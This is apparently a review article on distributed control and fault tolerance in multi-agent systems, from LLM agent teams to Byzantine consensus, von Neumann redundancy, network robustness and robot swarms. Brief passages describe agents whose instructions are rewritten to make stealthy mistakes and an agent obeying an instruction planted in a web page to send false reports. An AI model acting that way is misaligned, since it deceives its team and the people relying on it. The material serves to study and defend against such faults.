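# Distributed control and resilience in multi-agent AI systems

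## What distributed control and resilience mean

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a task, an environment or a communication channel. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, over several steps. Engineers have worked on these systems for decades, for uses that include robots, road traffic and power grids. Since about 2023, much of the new work has concerned agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A developer turns a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it run code, open files or search the web, and that returns the results to the model so it can continue.

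Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and the owner hands the problem to five language-model agents. One reproduces the double charge from customers' complaints. Another finds the faulty code, a third writes a fix, a fourth runs the tests, and a fifth reviews the result and decides whether it goes live. The owner could put one agent in charge of the rest or let all five coordinate among themselves, and in either case any of them may fail.

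*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, here the shop's code and the tools for running it. C is the topology, which determines which agents can message which. Ω is the orchestration policy, the set of rules for combining the agents' outputs, overruling them and deciding when to stop. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, at least until that memory fills up, whereas five agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it in the process.

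### Control, redundancy and self-organisation

Control is centralised when one agent or program assigns the work, checks it, or both. It is distributed, or decentralised, when many agents make decisions using local information and none of them is in charge. A system can also distribute the assigning but centralise the checking, as it would if the five agents picked their own tasks but sent every fix to the same reviewer.

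Redundancy means having more than one component, or more than one path for information, that can do the same job. A second tester is a redundant component. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a redundant path by giving one of their teams an extra route for a worker's evidence to reach the agent making the final decision. The extra route helped when the ordinary handover failed, because the evidence already existed, but not when the original request to the worker went missing, because then there was no evidence to send.

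Self-organisation is order that arises from the agents' interactions without being imposed from outside. If the shop's agents start out identical, and one ends up doing all the testing because it happened to run the tests first and the others left the job to it, that division of labour is self-organised. Distributed control does not require self-organisation, since a designer can fix all five roles in advance without appointing a leader.

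### Four structures, and several meanings for each

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, from complaint to location, fix, test and review. Five agents need only four links, but a break in any link cuts off every later agent from the work before it. In a flat structure, the agents exchange messages as peers. If every agent can reach every other, there are ten pairs, and the fixer can ask the first agent directly what the customers complained about. In a hierarchical structure, some agents direct or judge others. In the simplest form, one lead agent assigns tasks to the other four and collects the results. Independent agents each attempt the whole job alone, and a final step gathers their answers.

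More links between agents mean more communication, but a team of peers does not always have more overhead than a team with a lead agent. Kim and colleagues report overhead, relative to a single agent, of 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers, 285% for a team under a lead agent (which they call an orchestrator), and 515% for a hybrid with both an orchestrator and peer links.

Papers use names such as "hierarchy" and "flat" for different graphs. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses both inconsistently. It sketches a hierarchy as A → (B ↔ C), where B and C answer each other, but formally defines it as a tree without cycles, which rules out that exchange. Its sketch of a flat team, A ↔ B ↔ C, has no link between A and C, although its formal definition links every pair.

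| Structure | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | "Linear": one-way messages along a path | "Sequential": planner, worker, verifier, decision | Not tested |
| Flat | "Flat": two-way messages only; one of the two systems has just two agents | "Flat": the chain above plus one extra branch to the decision | "Decentralized": every agent linked to every other, in rounds of debate |
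| Hierarchical | "Hierarchical": one-way and two-way messages, for instance two debaters and a judge | "Hierarchical": one supervisor and one worker | "Centralized": one orchestrator linked to each of the others |
| Independent | Not tested | Not tested | "Independent": no contact between agents; a last step joins their outputs |

So Zhou and colleagues' finding that "flat" teams are the most tolerant of faults may not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that "hierarchical" teams are the most resilient.

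### Coordination through marks

Agents can also coordinate without sending each other anything. An ant that has found food lays a chemical, called a pheromone, on its way home. Other ants follow the trail, find the food and strengthen the trail. This is an example of stigmergy, in which an action leaves a mark in a shared environment and the mark prompts the next action, by the same agent or a different one. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build their nests. Because the marks fade, an ant colony can settle on short routes without any ant comparing them. In Argentine ants, according to *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, the pheromone on longer routes evaporates first because those routes get fewer passes, which leaves the colony with the shorter ones.

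Programmers can also coordinate through a shared code repository. Bolici, Howison and Crowston, in *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, give examples from volunteers writing instant-messaging software. One developer spotted the wrong month in a file and fixed it, apparently expecting colleagues to notice changes in the repository. Another liked a proposal in discussion but had doubts after looking at the code. These examples don't show how much of the coordination happened through the code.

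Software agents can work this way too. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 language-model agents that shared a repository and had no orchestrator. Their job was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software forced the later one to choose again. After finishing the work, the agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and removed the lock. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system with some help from an existing compiler.

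Heylighen argues in *Stigmergy* that a group like this can withstand the loss of a member, because if one agent fails to act, another will eventually do what is needed. That is plausible for the shop's five agents as long as the unfinished work is visible and any of them can do it. But a lock left behind by a crashed agent would keep the other four away from a task that nobody is doing. Carlini's sixteen agents ran into another limit. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But building Linux was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Having sixteen agents did not help until Carlini let an established compiler handle a random majority of the files, so that each agent met different bugs.

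### Kinds of fault

A crash is the simplest fault. The fixer stops and produces nothing more, and the other agents can detect this if somebody has set a deadline for its output.

Messages can also go missing, arrive late or arrive incomplete even when every agent is working properly. Zhou and colleagues caused such faults deliberately, a method known as fault injection, and checked which of the resulting failures were silent, meaning that they gave no immediate sign of trouble. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when a message had arrived without required content, and zero when the final handover of evidence had never arrived or had missed its deadline.

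A truncated message can therefore be worse than a lost one. If the tester's report should read "all tests pass except payments" and the last two words disappear, the reviewer sees a complete sentence and has no reason to ask for more. In one run of the experiment that Zhou and colleagues trace, the answer was correct, but the run still counted as a silent failure because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

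An agent can also make an honest error while doing its job as intended, as when the second agent blames the payment page for a fault in the server. Huang and colleagues distinguish clumsy agents from malicious ones, but simulate both in the same ways, either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it makes stealthy mistakes or by altering the messages it sends. The two look alike to the agents that receive their output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a language-model agent typically accepts a peer's flawed output and builds on it, where a human colleague might have questioned it, so a small early error can grow at every step.

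In a Byzantine fault, the most general kind, the faulty component may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different information to different peers. For example, the tester might report a pass to the fixer and a failure to the reviewer. This can happen without malice, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. When the fixer and the reviewer compare their conflicting reports, neither can be sure who is at fault. Mathematicians have proved limits on how many such members a group can have and still reach agreement.

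All of these can affect one agent or one message at a time, but a single cause can also make many agents fail together. Reid and colleagues describe one version, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Suppose an agent misses a certain kind of bug one time in ten. If five agents review the fix and their misses are independent, all five miss the bug with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. If they run on the same model and always miss the same bugs, the probability is still one in ten, and the four extra reviewers catch nothing the first one missed. This is called correlated failure, which means that components fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

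### Robust, resilient, safe

A system is robust if a fault barely reduces its performance, resilient if it recovers afterwards, and safe if it does no unacceptable harm. Suppose the five agents normally repair 80 bugs out of 100. If they still repair 76 while the tester is sending out false reports, they are robust to that fault. If they drop to 40, then return to 80 once the reviewer notices and replaces the tester, they are resilient but not very robust. In either case they could still be unsafe, for example if one of the repairs deleted the customer database.

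Zhou and colleagues measure robustness by what they call clean-conditional loss. They match each run that succeeds without a fault to a run with the fault, then calculate the share of these matched runs that fail. Their data also show recovery on one set of website-administration tasks, where agents requested information in a loop and one that lost an observation could sometimes get another. Of 110 runs in which an observation went missing, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs, which received no further table, all failed.

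The literature uses "resilience" more loosely than this. Huang and colleagues define it as the ability to recover from errors, but they report the drop in performance with a faulty agent present, which is closer to robustness. Where the difference does not matter, resilience can mean how well a system keeps or regains its performance after a fault.

Safety is separate from resilience. Reid and colleagues stress that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because new failures arise from the way the agents interact. A group can also be resilient in pursuing the wrong thing. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) offered colonies of the ant *Lasius niger* two identical feeders. When the feeders had plenty of room, the ants concentrated at one of them, and in 11 of 12 trials the feeder with more ants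 after five minutes also drew more over the full two hours. This does no harm when the feeders are identical. But in an earlier experiment cited in the paper, colonies of the same species failed to switch from a poor feeder to a better one that appeared later. Replacing lost foragers would not have helped, because the new ones would have followed the same trail. Crowding did help in the 2012 experiments. When feeding places were scarce, the colonies quickly moved most of their foragers to a larger feeder that appeared after fifteen minutes.

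The shop's agents could get stuck in much the same way. If the tests pass whenever the checkout page loads, the group can lose its fixer, restart it, recover completely and still release a fix that leaves customers charged twice. Carlini concluded from the compiler project that the program that verifies the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

### What goes when the centre goes

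A central agent is a single point of failure. If the lead agent crashes, the other agents wait for instructions. If it divides the job badly, all of them suffer because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents under an orchestrator generally cannot see the whole task. Removing the lead removes this weakness, but it also means losing the lead's review of the other agents' work, which catches some errors before they are passed on.

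Kim and colleagues tried to measure the value of that reading across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. One of their measures uses records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra effort coordination failures cause. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. The effect on finished tasks was far smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Nothing checked the independent agents' work, since the last step only joined their outputs together. Comparing them with the centralised teams therefore helps show the value of having a check, but gives little evidence on whether peers could do the checking as well as a boss.

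Carlini's project suggests that a team can work without a central assigner while keeping a central check. None of the 16 agents gave orders, but all of them worked against the same tests. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini tightened the tests to block such changes, though breakages remained a problem as the compiler neared the limits of the model's ability. However, a mistake in the shared tests misleads all 16 agents at once. Distributing control removes a single point of failure, but it also removes a point where errors are caught, unless the designer replaces it. Whether distributing control is worthwhile depends on which faults the group will meet, and on whether peers, spare agents or marks in the environment can catch the errors that the centre used to catch.

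## Theory: what redundancy and agreement can guarantee

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He assumed that each part gives a wrong output with probability ε and asked how small a designer could make δ, the maximum probability that the whole machine errs. His simplest method was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the majority output.

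### Voting, and what a shared cause does to it

Suppose the online shop replaces its one reviewer with five, each of which misjudges a fix 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same fix. There are ten ways to pick three reviewers out of five, so exactly three err with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Exactly four err 0.045% of the time, and all five 0.001%. In total, the majority is wrong 0.86% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three reviewers.

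Now suppose that 5% of fixes contain something that misleads all five reviewers at once, such as a false comment in the code. The majority is wrong on all of those fixes and on 0.86% of the rest, which makes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. That is nearly seven times the error rate without the shared cause, and adding reviewers barely helps, because even a thousand would be wrong on the 5%. Part of the increase comes from each reviewer's own error rate rising from 10% to 14.5%. But five independent reviewers with a 14.5% error rate would get only 2.4% of fixes wrong by majority, so most of the increase comes from reviewers being wrong on the same fixes.

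Voting can also raise the error rate when reviewers' errors are independent. If the fixes are so hard that each reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

A standard formula from statistics converts a group of correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents, n_eff is the effective number of agents, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The correlation is 0 if one agent's errors give no information about another's, and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The formula is based on how much the share of wrong agents varies from case to case. If a single agent's error has variance v, the average error of n independent agents has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each agent's error tends to come with errors from the n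 − 1 others. Setting the resulting variance equal to v/n_eff gives n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

In the example with the shared cause, two given reviewers are both wrong on 5.95% of fixes, compared with 2.1% if they were independent with the same error rates. This gives r = 0.31, so the five reviewers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

| Agents in use | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
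|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding agents can never raise n_eff above 1/r. At a correlation of r = 0.3, 100 agents cost five times as much as 20 but raise n_eff only from about 3.0 to 3.3. The value of r for language models has to be measured.

The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for the error of a majority vote. A majority of three independent reviewers, each with a 14.5% error rate, would be wrong 5.7% of the time. That is almost the same rate as for the five correlated reviewers, so in a majority vote the five are equivalent to about three independent reviewers, rather than the 2.2 given by the formula. Two groups with the same r can also differ in how often a majority is wrong, because r only describes pairs of reviewers.

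### The cost of reliability

Something also has to count the votes. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine cannot be more reliable than the last component, which produces its output. If the shop uses another language model to count the five verdicts, and that model gets the majority wrong 5% of the time, the error rate rises from 0.86% to 5.8% even when the reviewers are independent. A few lines of ordinary code would count the verdicts almost perfectly.

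Errors also build up over long sequences of steps. If a yes-or-no message passes through 100 agents and each one flips it 1% of the time, it arrives correct only 57% of the time. Voting along the way can prevent this. Suppose a component takes the majority of three inputs, each independently wrong with probability η, and itself fails with probability ε. Its output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

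If each component's failure probability, ε, is less than one-sixth and the inputs are initially correct more than half the time, repeated voting brings the error rate to a stable level a little above ε. For example, components that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 10%. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50% however accurate the original inputs were.

But the three inputs must have independent errors at every step, so each voter needs three sources of its own, each of those needs another three, and the number of components triples with every step. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. He then tried replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, which counted as "yes" if at least 93% of them carried a signal and "no" if at most 7% did. Because the result no longer depended on a single last component,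 the designer could make the error as small as they liked, provided each part failed less than about 1% of the time. But a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, using parts that failed 0.5% of the time, would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors.

Von Neumann treated failures as independent, though he acknowledged that it would be more realistic to let them depend on each other and on the state of the machine. He also saw that feedback could create dependence, because a circuit that receives its own output can store an error and keep repeating it. He proposed shuffling the wires in each bundle to stop this. Agents that read one another's drafts before they vote form a similar loop. Warren McCulloch, whose model of nerve cells von Neumann used, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they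 required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

### Why three cannot tolerate one traitor

A vote also requires the voters to judge the same thing, and a member with a Byzantine fault can prevent that by telling them different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease illustrated this problem with generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

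A group that contains B traitors can guarantee this with ordinary messages only if it has at least 3B + 1 members. Four members can tolerate one traitor, and seven can tolerate two. The shop's five agents can tolerate one, the same as four.

Two situations show why three members cannot tolerate even one faulty member. In both, the tester is the commander, and the fixer and reviewer are the lieutenants.

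1. The tester works properly and sends "pass" to both. The reviewer is faulty and tells the fixer that the tester sent "fail". The fixer must accept "pass", because that is what a working tester sent.
2. The tester is faulty. It sends "pass" to the fixer and "fail" to the reviewer. The reviewer works properly and tells the fixer, truthfully, that it received "fail".

The fixer receives the same messages in both situations: "pass" from the tester and a report of "fail" from the reviewer. Since it must accept "pass" in the first situation, it must also accept it in the second. By the same reasoning, the reviewer must accept "fail" in the second situation, because it received "fail" from the tester and cannot rule out that the fixer is the liar. Two working agents therefore accept different reports, which the rules forbid. More rounds of messages do not help, since a faulty agent can keep its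 story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which have led people to believe false results, and refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

The bound for larger groups follows from this case. Suppose a method let six agents tolerate two traitors. Three agents could then use it by each simulating two of the six. One traitor among the three would control at most two simulated agents, which the method could handle, so the three could tolerate one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists for six agents.

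Four agents can reach agreement in two rounds even if one of them lies. The commander sends its value to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct values each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three values and make the same choice, using an agreed default if there is no majority.

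This takes nine messages. The same method takes 156 messages for seven agents with two traitors and 3,609 for ten with three. These counts cover distributing only one member's value, though agents can reduce them somewhat by combining messages. Lamport and colleagues also show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they need only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other.

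The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Detecting a missing message requires synchronous communication, meaning a known limit on how long a message can take and clocks that roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks or some equivalent, no method works, even if a traitor can only stay silent.

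The bound also assumes that messages are unsigned. If agents can use unforgeable signatures, the fixer and the reviewer can compare the tester's two conflicting signed reports and know that the tester is faulty. Three agents can then tolerate one traitor, and in general a group can tolerate any number, in the sense that the loyal members will still agree with each other. However, a signature does not make a report true. If a working tester misreads its results and sends the same wrong report to everyone, the method ensures that they all use it.

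### Averaging without the extremes

When the agents have to settle on a number, such as an estimate of how many customers the shop overcharged, they can use a less demanding method. Each agent repeatedly discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest. Suppose there are seven agents, of which at most two are faulty. The honest agents start with 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the faulty ones send 0 and 100. A plain average is 22.9, far above anything an honest agent proposed. If each agent instead discards the two lowest values (0 and 10) and the two highest (14 and 100), the remaining values of 11, 12 and 13 average 12.

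Discarding two values at each end is enough even if the faulty agents choose less conspicuous numbers. If a faulty value survives, each agent has discarded two values at or below it and two at or above it. At most one of these four can come from the other faulty agent, so there is an honest value on each side. Every value in the average therefore lies within the honest range, and so does the average.

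The faulty agents can do more damage by sending different values to different peers. If both send 0 to three of the honest agents and 100 to the other two, the three are left with 10, 11 and 12 and move to 11, while the two are left with 12, 13 and 14 and move to 13. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values still shrinks from 4 to 2. If the faulty agents do the same again, it shrinks to 1.3 in the next round. The honest agents keep getting closer without having to identify the faulty ones.

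LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), studied a variant in which an agent always keeps its own value. It discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, where F is the number of faulty neighbours it is prepared for. In the example, with the faulty agents sending 0 and 100 to everyone, the honest agents move to 11.5, 12, 12, 12 and 12.5 after one round.

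The method guarantees only that the final value lies within the range of the honest agents' starting values, which means it can differ from their average. A faulty agent that keeps repeating a plausible number can pull the others towards it. In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, a faulty agent could not push the group outside this range but could have steered it to any value inside. This does little harm when the honest agents start close together and near the truth. But if the true number of overcharged customers were 100, the method would discard the one agent that had the right number.

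### When not everyone is connected

In the example, every agent hears from all the others. With fewer links, the averaging can fail even when no agent is faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent is connected to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. One group starts with the value 10 and the other with 20, and every agent is designed to tolerate two faulty neighbours. Each agent in the first group discards the two 20s it receives because they are the highest values it sees, and each agent in the second group discards its two 10s because they are the lowest, so no agent ever changes its value.

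This network has high connectivity, the usual measure of a network's strength, because cutting it in two would require removing five of its eight agents. Connectivity is the right measure for methods that relay messages along several separate routes, which need a connectivity of at least 2F + 1 and a group of at least 3F + 1 agents. But averaging uses only what an agent hears from its direct neighbours, so it depends on whether enough outside values reach the same agent.

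LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. An agent that discards up to F values at each end needs F + 1 outside neighbours before it is forced to use any of their values. Every agent in the network of eight needed three outside neighbours but had only two.

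The robustness a network needs depends on what the faulty agents can do. When at most F agents are faulty and they can send different values to different neighbours, the honest agents converge if and only if the network that remains without the faulty agents is (F + 1)-robust. This agrees with the Byzantine generals bound. With two faulty agents, the remaining network must be 3-robust. Seven fully connected agents leave five honest ones, whose network is 3-robust, but six leave only four, whose network is 2-robust.

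If each agent can have up to F faulty neighbours, and each faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, it is enough for the network to be (2F + 1)-robust. It has to be at least (F + 1)-robust, and there is an example of a 2F-robust network that fails. The extra margin matters because the only agent that connects two groups may be faulty.

LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to check whether an existing network is robust, since the definition covers every pair of groups, but a robust network is easy to build. Five fully connected agents form a 3-robust network, which stays 3-robust as it grows if each newcomer links to any three existing members. It can then tolerate one faulty neighbour per agent with far fewer links than full connection would need. The links do not all have to work all the time. When the researchers randomly dropped about half the links in nine out of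 every ten rounds, their simulated group still agreed, but more slowly. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) extended the approach to agents that do not act in step, provided a faulty agent sends the same message to all its neighbours.

### Losing the hubs

New nodes in a network often link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs while most have only a few links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), used simulations to compare such a network with one whose links were spread at random, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

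Removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to the network with hubs. Most of its nodes have few links, so a random failure usually hits one that few paths go through. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average path length, and the network broke into small pieces once about 18% of the nodes were gone. In the network without hubs, random and targeted removal had nearly the same effect. Paths grew steadily longer, and the network broke up at about 28%.

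Real networks behaved like the one with hubs. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on path lengths, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. Removing about 3% of the nodes, best-connected first, broke the network up. For a sample of web pages, the figure was 6.7%. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review, reports the same pattern in food webs, which fall apart after losing about 95% of species at random but only about 20% if the best-connected go first.

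These results come from simulations and concern only whether a path exists, not whether the nodes along it work correctly. A network with hubs need not be fragile. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that growth that favours well-connected members still produces robust networks if every newcomer makes enough links. In their simulation of 14 agents, the best-connected agent was faulty, and the others still reached agreement. Albert and colleagues, by contrast, removed hundreds of hubs from a network that had only two links for every node.

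A small team under a lead agent has little protection against random failure. The lead is a hub linked to every other agent, and in a team of five, a random crash hits it one time in five. Some hubs do not appear in the message graph. If five peers call the same language model from the same provider, an outage at that provider stops them all, however many links they have to each other.

### Recovering from any state

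All the methods so far limit the damage while some members are faulty. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, studied whether a system could recover by itself after something had scrambled its state. He called a system self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves and stays in legitimate states from then on, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the moves come in. This is difficult because each machine can see only its own state and those of its neighbours.

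Dijkstra's simplest example is a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should have the right to act. In the shop, this could be the right to release a change to the website. Each machine holds a whole number and can see the number of the machine on its left. The first machine may act if its number equals its neighbour's, and it then adds one to its own number, returning to zero after a fixed maximum. Every other machine may act if its number differs from its neighbour's, and it then copies that number. There must be at least as many possible numbers as machines.

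Suppose a fault leaves a ring of four machines, each of which can hold a number from 0 to 3, holding 0, 2, 1 and 3. The second, third and fourth machines all differ from their left-hand neighbours, so three machines have the right to act when only one should. If the second machine acts, it copies the 0, which gives 0, 0, 1, 3. If the third then acts, the numbers become 0, 0, 0, 3. Now only the fourth machine may act. It copies the 0, which makes all four equal and gives the right to the first machine. The first machine changes its number to 1, the second copies it, and the right travels around the ring from then on. The ring recovers without anyone detecting the fault or restarting anything, and it would also have recovered if the machines had acted in a different order.

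The first machine follows a different rule from the rest. Dijkstra says the crucial discovery for these rings was that the machines could not all be identical. So although self-stabilisation needs no controller, these rings need a designer to give one machine a special role.

It also does not keep the system safe during recovery. For the first two moves in the example, more than one machine had the right to release a change. Recovery also cannot start until the fault is over. If the third machine crashes for good, it never copies another number, and the right to act never gets past it. Byzantine methods tolerate members that stay faulty forever, but they require the working members to start correctly and follow the procedure throughout. Neither result is enough for a system that might face both kinds of problem.

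### The price of deciding separately

So far each agent has followed a simple rule. Finding the best rule is much harder when the agents have different information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman worked out how much harder in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (journal version 2002). They used a standard model of decisions over time, in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agents act, the state changes with known probabilities, and the agents receive a shared reward that depends on the state and their actions. The task is to find a plan that earns at least a given total reward in a given number of steps.

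If one agent sees the whole state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents that each see something different, the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, and their worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

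A single agent with partial information can summarise everything it has seen as probabilities for the possible states, and plan from those. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that several agents generally have no such summary. The fixer's best action depends on what the tester will do, which depends on what the tester has seen, and the fixer doesn't know that. The planner therefore has to choose an action for every possible history of each agent, and has to choose them all jointly. With two possible observations, two actions and five steps, each agent has 31 histories and about two billion possible plans, so two agents have more than 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

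The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle that shows why the problem is hard. Two agents who cannot communicate are each shown one position in an enormous grid, and each must name a tile to put there. They avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling, in which neighbouring tiles match. Since they could be shown any two positions, they can be sure of success only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty steps are enough to pick two positions from a grid of about a million cells, and every four additional steps make the grid four times larger. A problem with a short description can therefore require a huge amount of prior coordination.

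If the agents could freely share all their observations at every step, they would face the same problem as a single controller. The hardness thus comes from missing or limited communication, and a lead agent that receives only short summaries from its team still faces it. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the difficulty drops to NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, provided their observations together reveal the full state. That is still hard in general, but far below NEXP. Dividing the shop's work into parts that do not interact would therefore make it easier to plan as well as to carry out.

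These results concern how hard it is to find the best plan in the worst case. The theorem rules out any efficient general method for working out the best set of local rules, so designers mostly have to find rules by experiment. Many decentralised teams do well with plans that are good but not the best, and the theorem does not show that a central controller would outperform them.

### Where language models may not fit

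The Byzantine bound requires a limit B on how many members are faulty, and the voting arithmetic requires independent errors. Both assumptions are defensible for separate machines with separate power supplies. With five copies of one language model, the number of faulty members may be zero for most bugs and five for a bug beyond the model's ability, and no method of agreement helps in the second case. An agent still working on a long task when the deadline passes also counts toward B, because the others have to treat it as faulty even if its answer would have been right.

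A working member must also follow the procedure exactly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) emphasises that the theorem establishes that a suitable procedure exists, not that any particular group of agents will carry it out. In the paper's tests, prompted agents sometimes failed to agree even when few enough of them were faulty for agreement to be possible. One remedy is to put the procedure in ordinary code outside the model, so that the model supplies a value and the code selects which values to discard. Self-stabilisation raises a similar problem. A machine in Dijkstra's ring applies its rule correctly whatever number it holds, but a language model's state includes the text it has read, and a false statement or hostile instruction in that text may cause the model to stop following its rule.

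The software around an agent can sign its messages to prevent others from impersonating it, but a signature does not guarantee that a message is true. If the agent obeys an instruction planted in a web page and sends a false report, that report will still carry a valid signature.

Majority voting, as Lamport and colleagues note, depends on working components producing the same output from the same input. Two language-model agents can write different programs that both fix the bug, but a count of identical answers would treat them as disagreeing. Averaging is also a problem because bug fixes have no highest or lowest value. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by having each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to F of those that score lower than its own. On a suitable network, every answer the agent keeps then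 scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the guarantee covers only the scores, which a language model assigns, so the agent will keep a wrong answer if it is persuasive enough to score well.

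## Experiments with robot swarms

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that each act on what they can sense nearby, with no leader. For about twenty years, researchers have used swarms to test whether they keep working when some robots fail. Real robots can fail in ways that are easy to overlook in theory. For example, a robot's motors can fail while it keeps signalling to its neighbours.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, give five reasons for calling a swarm robust. It has no central part whose failure would stop everything, and its robots are simple, so each is less likely to break. It may also cope with a noisy environment, the loss of some robots, and even robots whose failures work against the group. They conclude that this tolerance "comes for free", whereas designers of conventional distributed systems have to work for it.

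Their own analysis found an important exception, a robot that can no longer drive but still counts as part of the swarm. They listed six ways a robot could fail and judged how a few such failures would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together or surrounding a target. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six, all involving this kind of fault, had a serious effect. A complete loss of power was the least harmful fault, because the other robots drove around the dead one.

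They also expressed this as a formula. If each robot has a probability p of losing only its motors and a probability q of failing completely, the reliability of a swarm of N robots is

R = (1 − p)ᴺ − qᴺ

Each additional robot makes it less likely that all the robots fail completely, but more likely that at least one loses its motors, which in the formula is enough to stop the swarm. If each robot has a 0.1% chance of losing its motors and a 10% chance of failing completely, the best number of robots is three. That is too few for the group behaviours to appear, and Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the figure literally.

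### One robot holding back the rest

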